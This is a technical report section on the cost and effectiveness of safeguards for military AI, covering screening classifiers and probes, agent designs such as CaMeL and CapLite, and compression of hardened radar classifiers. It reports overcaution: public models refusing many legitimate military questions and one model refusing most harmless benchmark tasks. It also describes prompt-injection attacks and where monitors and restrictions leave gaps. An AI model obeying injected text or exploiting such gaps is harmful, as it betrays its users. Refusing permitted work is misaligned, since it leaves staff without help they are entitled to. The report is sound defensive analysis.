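Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has published detailed figures for the computation that screening takes. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two extra language models, one that checks the user's request and one that checks the answer as the main model writes it. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They screen for content that would help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they guard against misuse by the user, not injected instructions. A military force could train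 similar classifiers to screen for injected instructions, and they would need about as much computation to run.

An early prototype of Anthropic's classifier resisted attack well but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic then added many more harmless examples to the training data, reset the alarm thresholds and switched to a smaller classifier model. The improved version blocked 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. It added 23.7% to the computation and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

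In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt that system and tested three successors. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computation for screening (older system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million test queries | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
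| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Reading the request and answer together helps because an answer in coded language may look harmless without the request. Reading both takes more computation because the larger of the two classifiers now has to read everything.

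Most of the later savings come from using the larger classifier only on suspicious exchanges. If the first check costs *c*₁, the second costs *c*₂, and a share *s* of exchanges needs both, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + s\,c_2$$

In the third system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second, larger one and passed about 10% of exchanges on to it. The average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 times what running the larger classifier on every exchange would take. The first classifier accounted for more than three quarters of that.

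The fourth system nearly eliminates the cost of the first check with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies these by fixed weights and adds them up to estimate the chance that the exchange is harmful:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

Here *a* is the activations, *w* and *b* are learned numbers, and *σ* converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The main model has already calculated *a*, so the probe adds very little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. With *c*₁ close to zero and 5.5% of exchanges passed on, the average computation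 falls from 0.43 to 0.055, an eightfold reduction, which matches the table.

The 3.5 in the table is relative to the older classifiers, not to the model they guard. If those classifiers still added about 24% to the guarded model's computation, the newest system would add less than 1%.

The improvement in security is less certain. Testers found one serious vulnerability in the newest system in about 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

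The refusal rates come from civilian traffic, which contains few questions about explosives or nerve agents. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe by itself flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. A unit that trains soldiers to survive a chemical attack could therefore have a refusal rate far above 0.05%.

Filters against injected instructions involve a similar choice. *CausalArmor* (2026) reports that trained classifiers take little computation but often block harmless documents, while systems that check or rewrite the text at every step add long delays. Its own method first estimates whether the agent's next action stems from the user's request or from outside text. It rewrites the outside text only if that text has the greater influence, so harmless tasks take about as long as they would with an unprotected agent.

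### Refusals of legitimate military requests

Developers also train the model itself to decline dangerous requests. This adds no computation, but a model trained for the public may refuse a soldier's routine question as dangerous.

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, measured refusals with 221 questions written by US Army veterans. Across 31 public models, outright refusal rates ranged from 26% for DeepSeek R1 to 98% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Some models also evaded up to 21% of the questions without refusing. One version of Grok refused 42% of the questions when it responded without reasoning first and 83% when it reasoned first.

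*ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of military doctrine, found refusal rates of at most 1.7% across its models. The two results differ mainly because of the questions. FitzGerald and colleagues asked the veterans for realistic, common queries that a model was likely to refuse, so their figures don't represent a typical day's work. GPT-5 Mini refused 95% of the veterans' questions but answered 94% of the ARMOR questions correctly. FitzGerald and colleagues work for a company that makes military language models, which gives them an interest in showing that public ones refuse too much. They tested the public versions of the models, and the versions on GenAI.mil may behave differently.

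Even the low ARMOR refusal rates could matter, because the refusals tended to involve high-stakes subjects, such as when soldiers may open fire and how they must treat detainees.

If a headquarters sends a model 10,000 legitimate queries a day and the model wrongly refuses 1% of them, staff have to rephrase 100 queries or answer them by other means. If each takes five minutes, they lose 500 minutes a day, about one person's working day. At the 0.05% rate of Anthropic's newest classifiers, they would lose 25 minutes.

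The average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for a few users. If 200 of the 10,000 queries resemble the veterans' questions and the model refuses half of those, they account for all 100 refusals. Most of the headquarters would never see a refusal, but the bomb-disposal or targeting staff could not rely on the model.

An agent suffers more from the same rate because it makes many requests per task. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of steps, independently of each other, and one block ends the task, an agent completes a 20-step task without interruption with probability

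$$0.99^{20} \approx 82\%$$

The filter would therefore stop 18% of legitimate tasks. At 0.05% per step, it would stop 1%.

### Limiting what an agent may do

Refusal training gives no guarantee against injected instructions, which may ask for something as ordinary as forwarding an email. CaMeL, a design for agents, instead prevents outside text from choosing the agent's actions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it divides the work:

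1. A planning model sees the user's request and a description of the tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program that lists every action the agent may take.
2. A second model reads the outside text and extracts or summarises what the program needs. It can't use tools that act on the world.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and can block an action that breaks a security rule.

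Suppose an officer asks an agent to summarise today's depot reports and email the summary to the logistics cell. The program reads the reports, has the second model summarise them, and sends the result to one address. An instruction hidden in a report can distort the summary, but it can't add a second email, because the program was complete before it read any of the reports.

Agents often need to change their plans after reading something, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the planning model's program already provides for the change. If the figures missing from a depot report are listed as being in another file, an ordinary agent opens that file, while a CaMeL agent opens it only if its program includes that step.

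The table shows the share of harmless tasks that agents completed in civilian tests. The first three rows come from Peters-Gill and colleagues. The last comes from *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), which tested 15 open models, 13 of them small enough to run on a laptop or in a vehicle.

| Test | Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial maintenance | GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% |
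| Industrial maintenance | Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| Office, banking and travel, with several agents | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Office, banking and travel, with one agent | Average of 15 open models | 59.4% | 24.9% |

The losses tend to be smaller for more capable models, which write better programs. With one of the small models, CaMeL had no working program in 68% of runs. Across the 15 models, it used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an unprotected agent, partly because the models had to keep repairing faulty programs. In *ActGuard*, another 2026 study of agents under attack, which used a different model and benchmark, an unprotected agent took 53.5 seconds per task, while CaMeL took 212 seconds and completed none of the tasks.

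In return, CaMeL cut the attacks' average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2% in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. The remaining attacks got through when one agent copied outside text into its instructions to another. An extended version that passes such text separately stopped them all, but its average completion rate on the maintenance tasks was about 3 percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL's.

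GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models, resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so in that test the restriction lowered task completion by 13 points with no measured gain in security. However, the test used a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large competition in which people adapted their attacks to the model and had some success against every leading model tested. An enemy intelligence service would also adapt its attacks, so a structural limit is more valuable than the benchmark result suggests.

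Training against attacks can also make a model refuse harmless work. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of a benchmark's 97 harmless office, banking and travel tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the benchmark with attacks, in which case it might refuse less often in real use.

Stopping the last few successful attacks can greatly reduce the number of harmless tasks an agent completes. In *SPA* (2026), an agent that planned before reading outside text completed 53% of harmless tasks and let 0.4% of attacks succeed. Adding controls on where information could flow lowered attack success to zero and task completion to 29%. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), one combination of four defences also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 5% of harmless tasks. With a lighter pair of defences, the agent completed 77.5% and let 0.4% of attacks succeed, using 40% fewer tokens than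 an unprotected agent. The pair was less strict than CaMeL about actions that change something, such as sending or deleting a file.

Another way to keep an agent useful is to have it ask a person before each risky action, which shifts work to the staff. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) compares designs by how many approvals they need. In that paper, hiding outside text from the planning model cut the number of approvals by a factor of 1.7, with similar task completion, because fewer actions broke a rule.

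The restrictions are harder to apply to an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because it normally looks at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program in advance that set out what to do in each situation the agent might meet. These programs averaged 213 lines, four times as long as CaMeL's programs for ordinary tools. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, and an attacker could still use a fake button to steer it down one of the planned paths.

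None of these limits guarantees that the agent's output is true. Xu and colleagues excluded attacks that only tried to insert a sentence into the final answer when calculating their success rate, because their defence does not address such attacks. Inserting that sentence may be the attacker's whole aim when the target is an intelligence analyst.

### Data centres, laptops and vehicles

A data centre has the capacity to run a second model. At two bytes per parameter, a main model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes and a classifier with 4 billion takes up 8. Together they fill about a fifth of the memory of one of the data-centre GPUs described earlier. One classifier can also serve many users, since it reads only the few exchanges that a probe flags.

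On a laptop with 64 gigabytes, the same two models would leave 2 gigabytes for the operating system and the text. The owner would have to do without the classifier or choose a smaller main model, which would give worse answers to every question. A vehicle has the same problem if its computer also runs a vision model. At two bytes per parameter, a language model with 4 billion parameters would by itself fill the memory of an 8-gigabyte Jetson Orin Nano.

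A probe suits this equipment much better. For the 27-billion-parameter model, it has about 188,000 numbers and takes up 0.4 megabytes. On a fixed collection of past attacks, Cunningham and colleagues' probe did almost as well as a full classifier when both refused 0.1% of ordinary queries, but attackers had not designed those attacks to beat the probe. The laptop also has no second classifier to correct false alarms. If it refused everything that Anthropic's system passes on for a second check, it would refuse 5.5% of queries. The force would have to set a higher threshold and let more attacks through. It also needs access to the model's activations, which a supplier may not provide, and has to train a new probe whenever the model changes.

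CaMeL needs little extra memory because one model can do both the planning and the reading. On a laptop, its main drawbacks are that it is slow and leaves some tasks unfinished. At an average of 500 tokens per second, the unprotected agent in Xu and colleagues' tests would take 56 seconds per task, and CaMeL would take more than three minutes.

Xu and colleagues designed CapLite for small models, which often fail to write working programs. The model only has to list its intended actions before it reads any outside text. Fixed software then allows an action that changes something only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or destination. None of 13,935 attacks made the agent take a harmful action, compared with 20 for CaMeL and 2,322 for the unprotected agent. CapLite used 17,100 tokens per task, which took 34 seconds on the same laptop.

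The protected agent completed 28.1% of harmless tasks, less than half as many as the unprotected agent. In 43% of the failures, the model had left a necessary action out of its list. In about a tenth of them, the software stopped to ask for confirmation because the user had described a recipient without naming one, and the test counted this as a failure. Those tasks might succeed in practice with a soldier at the keyboard to answer, but an agent running unattended in a vehicle would have to wait.

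## Making hardened models smaller and faster

Many of the defences described so far need more memory or time than a small onboard computer can spare. Compressing a hardened model can recover some of both. Pruning removes parts of the model, and quantisation stores its numbers with fewer bits. On one radar classifier, the two together cut the model's size by a factor of 18 and its robust accuracy by about two percentage points. The gain in speed depends heavily on the chip, and some compressed models run more slowly than the originals.

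### How pruning and quantisation work

The simplest form of pruning sets the parameters closest to zero to exactly zero, on the assumption that they contribute least. Engineers then usually train the model a little longer so that the remaining parameters can compensate. This form of pruning leaves zeros scattered through the network, and most chips take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number.

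Structured pruning removes whole channels from a network. A channel is the output of one filter in a layer, and each filter responds to a different feature of the image. The pruned network is an ordinary network with fewer channels, which any chip can run. Each layer takes the previous layer's channels as input, so halving the channels throughout a network removes about three quarters of its multiplications.

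Quantisation replaces each parameter *w*, normally a 32-bit number, with a small whole number *q*:

$$q = \text{round}(w/s), \qquad w \approx s\,q$$

Here *s* is the step between neighbouring values. With 8 bits, *q* can run from −127 to 127. If the largest parameter in a layer is 0.5, the step is about 0.004, and rounding changes each parameter by at most 0.002. The model takes up a quarter of its original memory. With 4 bits it takes up an eighth, but *q* runs only from −7 to 7 and the rounding errors are 18 times larger.

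### Why compression can weaken a hardened model

Networks that are easy to prune also tend to be easier to attack, as Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, show. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix *W*. The matrix's singular values *σ*₁, *σ*₂ and so on measure how strongly it amplifies inputs in different directions, and their squares add up to a measure of the overall size of the parameters:

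$$\lVert W \rVert_F^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots$$

Suppose the squares of a layer's singular values sum to 1. Each singular value is 0.1 if 100 directions share this sum equally, but 0.5 if only four do. An engineer can easily shrink the four-direction layer by discarding the other 96 directions, but an attacker who aims a small change along one of the four gets five times the effect that the same change would have in the 100-direction layer. Something similar happens when a few channels dominate a layer.

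Barsbey and colleagues found in tests on CIFAR-10 that networks trained to be compressible had lower robust accuracy than ordinary networks, even with adversarial training. The compressible networks withstood heavy pruning better, but never matched an unpruned ordinary network. The researchers therefore favour moderate pruning combined with another method, such as quantisation.

Rounding a model's parameters to 8 bits changes them so little that it barely affects robustness. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) tested this on two civilian models that read brain-wave recordings. They measured how similar the direction in which an attacker would push an input to fool the original model was to the direction for a compressed version, on a scale where 1 means identical. For one of the models, the 8-bit version scored 0.998, while a version with half its parameters removed scored 0.921. Attacks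 prepared against the original kept 99% of their effect on the 8-bit version. If this also holds for vision models, a force that puts the full model on large drones and the 8-bit version on small ones gains almost no diversity, and an attacker who steals one model can prepare attacks that work on both.

Coarser rounding has larger and less predictable effects. According to *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025), it weakens attacks that change each pixel slightly but does not stop adversarial patches, which can still work when transferred between versions of a network with different numbers of bits. Some of the apparent protection against small changes may come from weak tests. *Breaking TinyML* reports that quantised networks look at least as robust as full-precision ones under standard attacks, but it also presents a two-step attack designed for quantised networks that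 is more effective than the standard ones.

Quantised models can also lose more accuracy in unusual conditions than in ordinary ones. In *Recti-Q* (2026), 4-bit quantisation lowered the accuracy of several image classifiers by less than one point on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but one of them lost 5.6 points on photographs with severely altered contrast. Smoke and haze also change contrast, so a buyer who tests a 4-bit model only on clear images could miss a loss that appears in the field.

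### Why studies of compression disagree

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, studied models small enough for devices such as microcontrollers. In *The Effects of Compounded Model Size Reductions on Adversarial Robustness*, Austria, Begoli and Sadovnik (2025) combined adversarial training with pruning, quantisation and clustering, which makes groups of parameters share one value. These techniques generally reduced robustness. Combining them reduced it no further than using one alone, and some may have helped against very small changes to the input.

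Other teams found almost no loss of robust accuracy. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, removed 80% of the parameters of a small, adversarially trained network that reads handwritten digits, then retrained it. Its robust accuracy fell from 91.2% to 89.6%, about as much as it varies between training runs. In the brain-wave study, removing half the parameters or rounding to 8 bits changed robust accuracy by less than one point.

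The results differ partly because the teams trained different models on different tasks. Handwritten digits are so easy to tell apart that even a small network has more parameters than it needs, while harder tasks leave fewer spare. The brain-wave models had no adversarial training, so they had less robustness to lose. Under attack, one of them was right 23% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among its four classes.

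The kind of pruning and the training that follows it also matter. In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) retested published methods under the same conditions, using AutoAttack with changes of up to 8 levels. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three of these methods, all applied to the same network design.

| Method | Training after pruning | Unpruned | 90% of single parameters removed | 90% of filters removed |
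|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | Adversarial training | 49.5% | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| RADMM | Adversarial training | 44.4% | 43.7% | 37.3% |
| PwoA | Imitating the unpruned model | 49.5% | 45.4% | 28.6% |

All three lost robustness, as in the Oak Ridge study, and lost more when they removed whole filters, which is also what makes a model faster on ordinary chips. PwoA, which did not continue adversarial training, lost by far the most when it removed filters.

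With ten classes, random guessing is right 10% of the time, so PwoA's lead over guessing shrank from 39 percentage points to 19. Its accuracy on unattacked images was only about 1.5 points below HARP's, so testing on those images alone would hardly have shown a difference between the two.

Too much pruning can make a model look secure. When Rehman and Shafique removed 70% of one model's parameters, its clean accuracy fell from 57% to 26% and its robust accuracy stayed at 24%. By the formula given earlier, the attack success rate fell from 60% to under 8%, but only because the model already misclassified most inputs without an attack.

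### ARMOR, a compressed radar classifier

Synthetic aperture radar builds images from the echoes of microwave pulses, so it works at night and through cloud. Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, present a system that hardens and compresses models for recognising targets in such images, and designs an FPGA circuit to match. It has no connection with the doctrine test of a similar name. The process has five steps:

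1. Train the model with adversarial training, using ten attack steps and changes of up to 8 levels.
2. Estimate each channel's importance *S* and the hardware saving *g* from removing it, then remove the channel with the highest *g*/*S*.
3. Attack the smaller model with 20 steps. Keep removing channels until robust accuracy has dropped by more than 5% of its original value, and save copies of the model along the way.
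4. Give the saved models ten more rounds of adversarial training, then convert their parameters to 8 bits.
5. Choose one model and generate a circuit for it.

The importance score estimates how much the loss would change without the channel. A channel's priority for removal is the saving divided by this score. If removing one channel would save 10 microseconds and its importance is 2, its priority is 5. Removing another would save only 4 microseconds, but its importance is 0.5, so its priority is 8 and it is removed first. The saving can also be measured in multiplications or memory, depending on what the engineer wants to reduce.

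The table shows the results for AlexNet, an early image classifier, on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of ground vehicle.

| Version | Size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hardened model | 228 MB | 92.3% | 75.4% |
| 8-bit | 57 MB | 92.1% | 74.7% |
| Pruned | 50 MB | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Pruned and 8-bit | 12.5 MB | 92.4% | 73.1% |

Pruning shrank the model by a factor of 4.6 and quantisation by a further factor of 4, or about 18 in total. The 2.3-point loss in robust accuracy amounts to 56 of the 2,425 test images.

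AlexNet is easy to shrink because it is much larger than it needs to be. In the same study, compression reduced a more modern design, Two-Stream, from 1 MB to 0.18 MB, with a clean accuracy of 94.1% and a robust accuracy of 82.5%. Its parameters would fit in the working memory of the microcontroller described earlier. Replacing AlexNet with Two-Stream therefore saves more memory than compressing AlexNet, and it raises robust accuracy.

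Wickramasinghe and colleagues also tested AlexNet on the ZCU104, a small FPGA board with the same amount of on-chip memory as a current space-grade chip and somewhat fewer circuits. Pruning for speed cut the time per image from 2.55 to 0.49 milliseconds and robust accuracy from 74.7% to 71.6%. Saving two milliseconds would make no difference to a drone's safe speed, but a satellite has far more to process. A radar image 10,000 pixels across contains about 6,100 pieces of the size this model takes as input. Classifying them all would take 16 seconds with the unpruned model and 3 seconds with the pruned one. In those 16 seconds, the satellite could instead run five pruned passes on each piece, enough for a small ensemble.

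Radiation in orbit can corrupt a model's stored parameters, and hardening may make the model less able to tolerate this damage. When Dangarikar and Merkel set random parameters to zero, adversarially trained networks lost accuracy sooner than ordinary ones, and the gap was clear once more than 20% of the parameters had been zeroed. Pruning did not consistently make the networks more vulnerable. Such heavy damage is an extreme test, and results varied widely between runs.

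The evidence for ARMOR's robustness has several gaps. MSTAR has only 2,747 training images, and the study's other dataset, of ships, has 500. The attacker changes pixels in the finished radar image, whereas a real enemy would have to put reflectors around a vehicle or transmit interference. All the robust accuracies come from one attack method, projected gradient descent. When Piras and colleagues retested pruned models with AutoAttack, robust accuracy was typically 3 to 6 points lower than the original papers reported with projected gradient descent. A similar drop for ARMOR would exceed the whole loss that it attributes to compression.

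On the ship images, converting a pruned model to 8 bits lowered its clean accuracy from 54.2% to 52.8% but raised its robust accuracy from 39.8% to 40.7%. This gain needs a closer check because it may be chance, or rounding may have made the attack harder to calculate without making the model safer. Rehman and Shafique tested for the rounding problem by preparing attacks on their 32-bit model and using them on the 8-bit version. These attacks worked no better than direct ones, which suggests that their direct attacks were sound.

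### Testing the headline speed-ups

*ARMOR* reports that its FPGA runs up to 68 times faster than a CPU. That figure compares a compressed AlexNet on the FPGA with an uncompressed one on the CPU, using the ship images. The times below are for the vehicle images, on a larger FPGA than the ZCU104.

| Chip | Version of AlexNet | Time per image | Multiple of the fastest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | Original | 10.90 ms | 50 |
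| CPU | Pruned and 8-bit | 1.27 ms | 5.8 |
| GPU | Original | 1.08 ms | 4.9 |
| GPU | 8-bit | 0.41 ms | 1.8 |
| GPU | Pruned and 8-bit | 0.40 ms | 1.8 |
| FPGA | 8-bit | 0.98 ms | 4.5 |
| FPGA | Pruned and 8-bit | 0.22 ms | 1 |

Compression alone lets the CPU run a model more than eight times faster. When both chips run equally compressed models, the FPGA is 1.8 times faster than the GPU on one of the three models and about as fast on another. Without pruning, the GPU runs AlexNet more than twice as fast as the FPGA.

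The energy saving is more convincing. With the same compressed model, the GPU used 32 millijoules per image and the FPGA used 6. Dividing energy by time gives about 80 watts for the GPU and 25 for the FPGA. That difference matters in orbit, since *Hardware-Aware Deployment of Joint SAR Compression and Despeckling on FPGA* (Léonard, Sica and Schulz, 2026) puts the power budget of a small satellite's payload at 20 to 95 watts. However, the test used a workstation GPU and ran it inefficiently, one image at a time. A Jetson would have been a fairer comparison for use on a drone.

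### Why pruning barely helps on a GPU

Pruning removed two thirds of AlexNet's multiplications but shortened its running time on the GPU by only 2%. At the GPU's peak speed, the original model's multiplications would take about 5 microseconds, but the measured time was 1,078 microseconds. Nearly all the time must therefore go to other work, such as starting each operation and moving data, which pruning channels does little to reduce.

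Pruning can make even a large model slower if it leaves the model with dimensions that the GPU handles slowly. GPUs multiply numbers in blocks of fixed size, and their software has fast routines only for certain dimensions. In *Why Smaller Is Slower?*, Xin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) timed one step of a language model on a data-centre GPU. Increasing one dimension from 128 to 129 made the step take about 90% longer, because 129 is not a multiple of 8 and the software switched to a slower routine. Removing 15% of the parameters of Llama-3-8B, an open language model, raised its running time from 100 to 138 milliseconds. When the team chose dimensions that suited the GPU, with the same limit on parameters, the time fell to 88 milliseconds.

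On the Jetson TX2's embedded GPU, *Performance Aware Convolutional Neural Network Channel Pruning for Embedded GPUs* (2020) found that running time falls in steps as channels are removed, so removing a few may save no time. Quantisation can even slow a model down. On an Orin Nano, Rehman and Shafique's 8-bit conversion made one of two models 26% faster and the other 2.1 times slower, probably because the software ran one operation at full precision and had to keep converting the numbers.

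An FPGA circuit can match the pruned model. In ARMOR's design, the number of clock cycles for one layer is roughly

$$\left\lceil \frac{C_{\text{out}}}{N} \right\rceil \times H \times W \times (C_{\text{in}} + 14)$$

where *C*<sub>in</sub> and *C*<sub>out</sub> are the numbers of channels entering and leaving the layer, *H* and *W* are the height and width of its output, and *N* is the number of channels the circuit calculates at once. The small FPGA handles eight at once. With 64 channels in and 64 out, each output position takes 8 × 78 = 624 cycles. With 32 of each it takes 4 × 46 = 184, so the layer runs 3.4 times faster.

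In this formula, too, time falls in steps. Cutting 64 output channels to 57 saves no time in that layer because the circuit still needs eight rounds, but cutting to 56 saves a round. ARMOR uses such formulas to choose which channels to remove. In a comparison without further training, this almost always gave higher robust accuracy at the same speed than choosing by importance alone, especially after heavy pruning.

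### Engineering time for a purpose-built circuit

Léonard and colleagues describe the development of a purpose-built circuit as long and expensive, and each new model needs its own. *hls4ml* (2025), which presents software for turning neural networks into FPGA circuits, reports that the task still takes considerable experience and time. ARMOR automates much of the design work, and its formulas predict a layer's running time to within about 2.5% without building anything. The chosen design still has to go through synthesis, which turns it into a circuit layout. *wa-hls4ml* (2025) reports that just estimating a design's resource needs through synthesis can take hours.

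Military models may change often. Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones* describes a $99.7 million contract to update mine-detection models in days instead of months. If building and testing a new FPGA circuit takes three days, the FPGA runs an outdated model 7% of the time when the model changes every six weeks, and 43% of the time when it changes every week. With weekly changes, a GPU that can load the new model immediately may be the better choice despite its lower speed.

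Engineers can avoid most rebuilding by keeping the pruned model's shape and retraining only its parameters. A fusion-research team did this in *FPGA-Accelerated Real-Time Beam Emission Spectroscopy Diagnostics at DIII-D* (2025), loading new parameters into a running FPGA without synthesizing the design again. Recognizing a new type of vehicle would normally require another output, which changes the model's shape, but a designer could include a few spare outputs from the start.

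Another option is a general-purpose circuit that runs many different models. Engineers install it once and load each new model as data, though it may support only 8-bit numbers and a limited set of operations. Léonard and colleagues cite a purpose-built circuit with 1.5 times the throughput of a general-purpose one. ARMOR's designs are somewhat slower so that they can also fit small chips. SMART, an earlier and more specialised radar design, took 0.14 milliseconds per image at the same clock rate, compared with ARMOR's 0.32.

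### Choosing between designs with a Pareto front

Compression usually produces several candidates, and an engineer can discard some of them without deciding how much robustness is worth. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The designs that no other design dominates form the Pareto front. These are the four versions of AlexNet that Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested on the small FPGA, all with 8-bit parameters:

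| Design | Time per image | Robust accuracy | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned for speed | 0.49 ms | 71.6% | 9.9 MB |
| Pruned for fewer multiplications | 0.82 ms | 73.1% | 12.5 MB |
| Pruned for on-chip memory | 1.29 ms | 74.5% | 9.2 MB |
| Unpruned | 2.55 ms | 74.7% | 57.0 MB |

Finding the front for two measures means sorting the designs from best to worst on one and keeping each design that beats every earlier one on the other. When the four designs are sorted from fastest to slowest, robust accuracy rises with every row, so all four stay. Two of them meet a one-millisecond limit, and an engineer with that limit would choose the more robust one, the version with fewer multiplications.

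The version pruned for on-chip memory is the smallest, with a robust accuracy of 74.5%. The versions pruned for speed and for fewer multiplications are both larger and less robust, so an engineer can discard them if speed doesn't matter. The unpruned version remains an option because it is slightly more robust, but its lead of 0.25 points, or six test images, is too small to be reliable. Few engineers would accept a model six times as large and half as fast for that gain.

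Leaving a measure out of the comparison can eliminate a useful design. Attn-CNN, another model in the study, took 3.97 milliseconds on the same FPGA when pruned for on-chip memory, with a robust accuracy of 72.9%. The AlexNet version pruned for on-chip memory was faster and had higher robust accuracy. But Attn-CNN correctly classified 96.7% of clean images, compared with 92.9% for that AlexNet, so it belongs on the front for a force that expects most of its images to be free of attacks.

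## Calculating when hardening is worth its cost

The choice between those two radar classifiers depends on how often the enemy attacks. A hardened model usually does slightly worse than an ordinary one when nobody attacks and much better when somebody does, so at some attack rate the two perform equally well. That rate is easy to calculate, but the real attack rate is much harder to estimate because there is little public evidence.

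### The break-even attack rate

Call each occasion on which the system has to get something right, such as identifying a vehicle, an encounter. Suppose hardening lowers the success rate by *L* when there is no attack and raises it by *G* when there is one. If the enemy attacks in a share *p* of encounters, hardening gains *pG* on average and loses (1 − *p*)*L*. It pays when the gain exceeds the loss, which means

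$$p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

The success rates below are invented.

| Model | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 27% |
| Hardened | 92% | 80% |
| Hardened, with ten more points lost to delay | 82% | 70% |

Without the delay, *L* is 3 points and *G* is 53, so hardening raises the overall success rate if the enemy attacks in more than 3/56, or 5.4%, of encounters. If the enemy attacks in 100 of 1,000 encounters, the ordinary model succeeds 882 times and the hardened one 908 times. If it attacks in only 20, the ordinary model succeeds 936 times and the hardened one 918 times.

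If the defence also slows the system, and the delay loses it ten points in both cases, *L* rises to 13, *G* falls to 43 and the threshold becomes 23%. The sum of *L* and *G* stays at 56, so each further point lost to delay raises the threshold by about 1.8 percentage points.

Of the two radar classifiers, AlexNet had 3.8 points lower clean accuracy than Attn-CNN but 1.6 points higher robust accuracy. AlexNet is therefore more accurate overall only if the enemy attacks more than 70% of the images.

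### Missed threats and wrongly struck civilians

So far, every failure counts the same, whether a drone overlooks a missile launcher or strikes a civilian bus. A force can instead weight each kind of error by the harm it does. *L* then becomes the extra harm that hardening causes when there is no attack, and *G* becomes the harm it prevents under attack.

Suppose the three points lost in the example consist of two more missed threats and one more wrongly struck civilian vehicle per 100 encounters, while the 53 points gained are all threats that the ordinary model would have missed. If a wrongful strike counts as *w* missed threats, the threshold is

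$$\frac{2+w}{55+w}$$

Hardening is worthwhile above an attack rate of 18% when *w* is 10, and above 50% when *w* is 50. The threshold is lower if some attacks make the model mistake civilian vehicles for targets. If five of the 53 prevented errors are wrongful strikes and *w* is 10, it drops from 18% to 11%.

Clean and robust accuracy are not enough for this calculation, because neither measure separates the two kinds of error. Engineers also cannot set *w* by measurement, and the rules for authorising a weapon may forbid a trade-off even when the calculation shows a net benefit.

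### Fewer units for the same money

Hardening raises the price of each drone, so a force can buy fewer of them on the same budget. If each drone has one encounter and every success is worth the same, the force can account for this by dividing the hardened model's success rates by 1 + *h*/*c*, where *c* is the price of a drone without hardening and *h* is the amount hardening adds.

Adding the $500 computer from the earlier example to a $5,000 drone reduces the hardened rates from 92% and 80% to the equivalent of 83.6% and 72.7%. The threshold rises from 5.4% to 20%, or to 28% for a $3,000 drone. In both cases, the price of the computer raises the threshold more than the three points of lost accuracy do.

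Adversarial training avoids most of this because it adds nothing to the price of each drone unless engineers choose a larger network. An extra million dollars spent on training would come to about $33 per drone across a fleet of 30,000. The number of drones also matters less if a force already has more drones than targets.

### How the enemy chooses when to attack

How often an enemy attacks depends partly on the defence. An attack takes paint, labour and intelligence work, so an enemy is likely to attempt one only if it lowers the drone's success rate enough to justify the effort. In the example, an attack lowers the ordinary model's success rate by 68 percentage points and the hardened model's by only 12.

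| Smallest reduction worth the enemy's effort | Ordinary model's success | Hardened model's success |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 12 points | 27%, under attack | 80%, under attack |
| Between 12 and 68 points | 27%, under attack | 92%, no attack |
| More than 68 points | 95%, no attack | 92%, no attack |

In the break-even formula, *p* should be the rate at which the enemy would attack an unhardened system, which nobody can observe while the defence is in place. In the middle row, hardening deters the enemy completely, so the force sees no attacks. Using zero for *p* would make the defence look like a waste, but removing the defence would bring the attacks back and cut the success rate from 92% to 27%.

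A force may not need to harden every drone. If the enemy cannot tell which drones are hardened, and a share *x* of them is, an attack reduces success by 68 − 56*x* points on average. An enemy that attacks only when it expects a reduction of at least 30 points would stop once more than about 68% of the drones were hardened.

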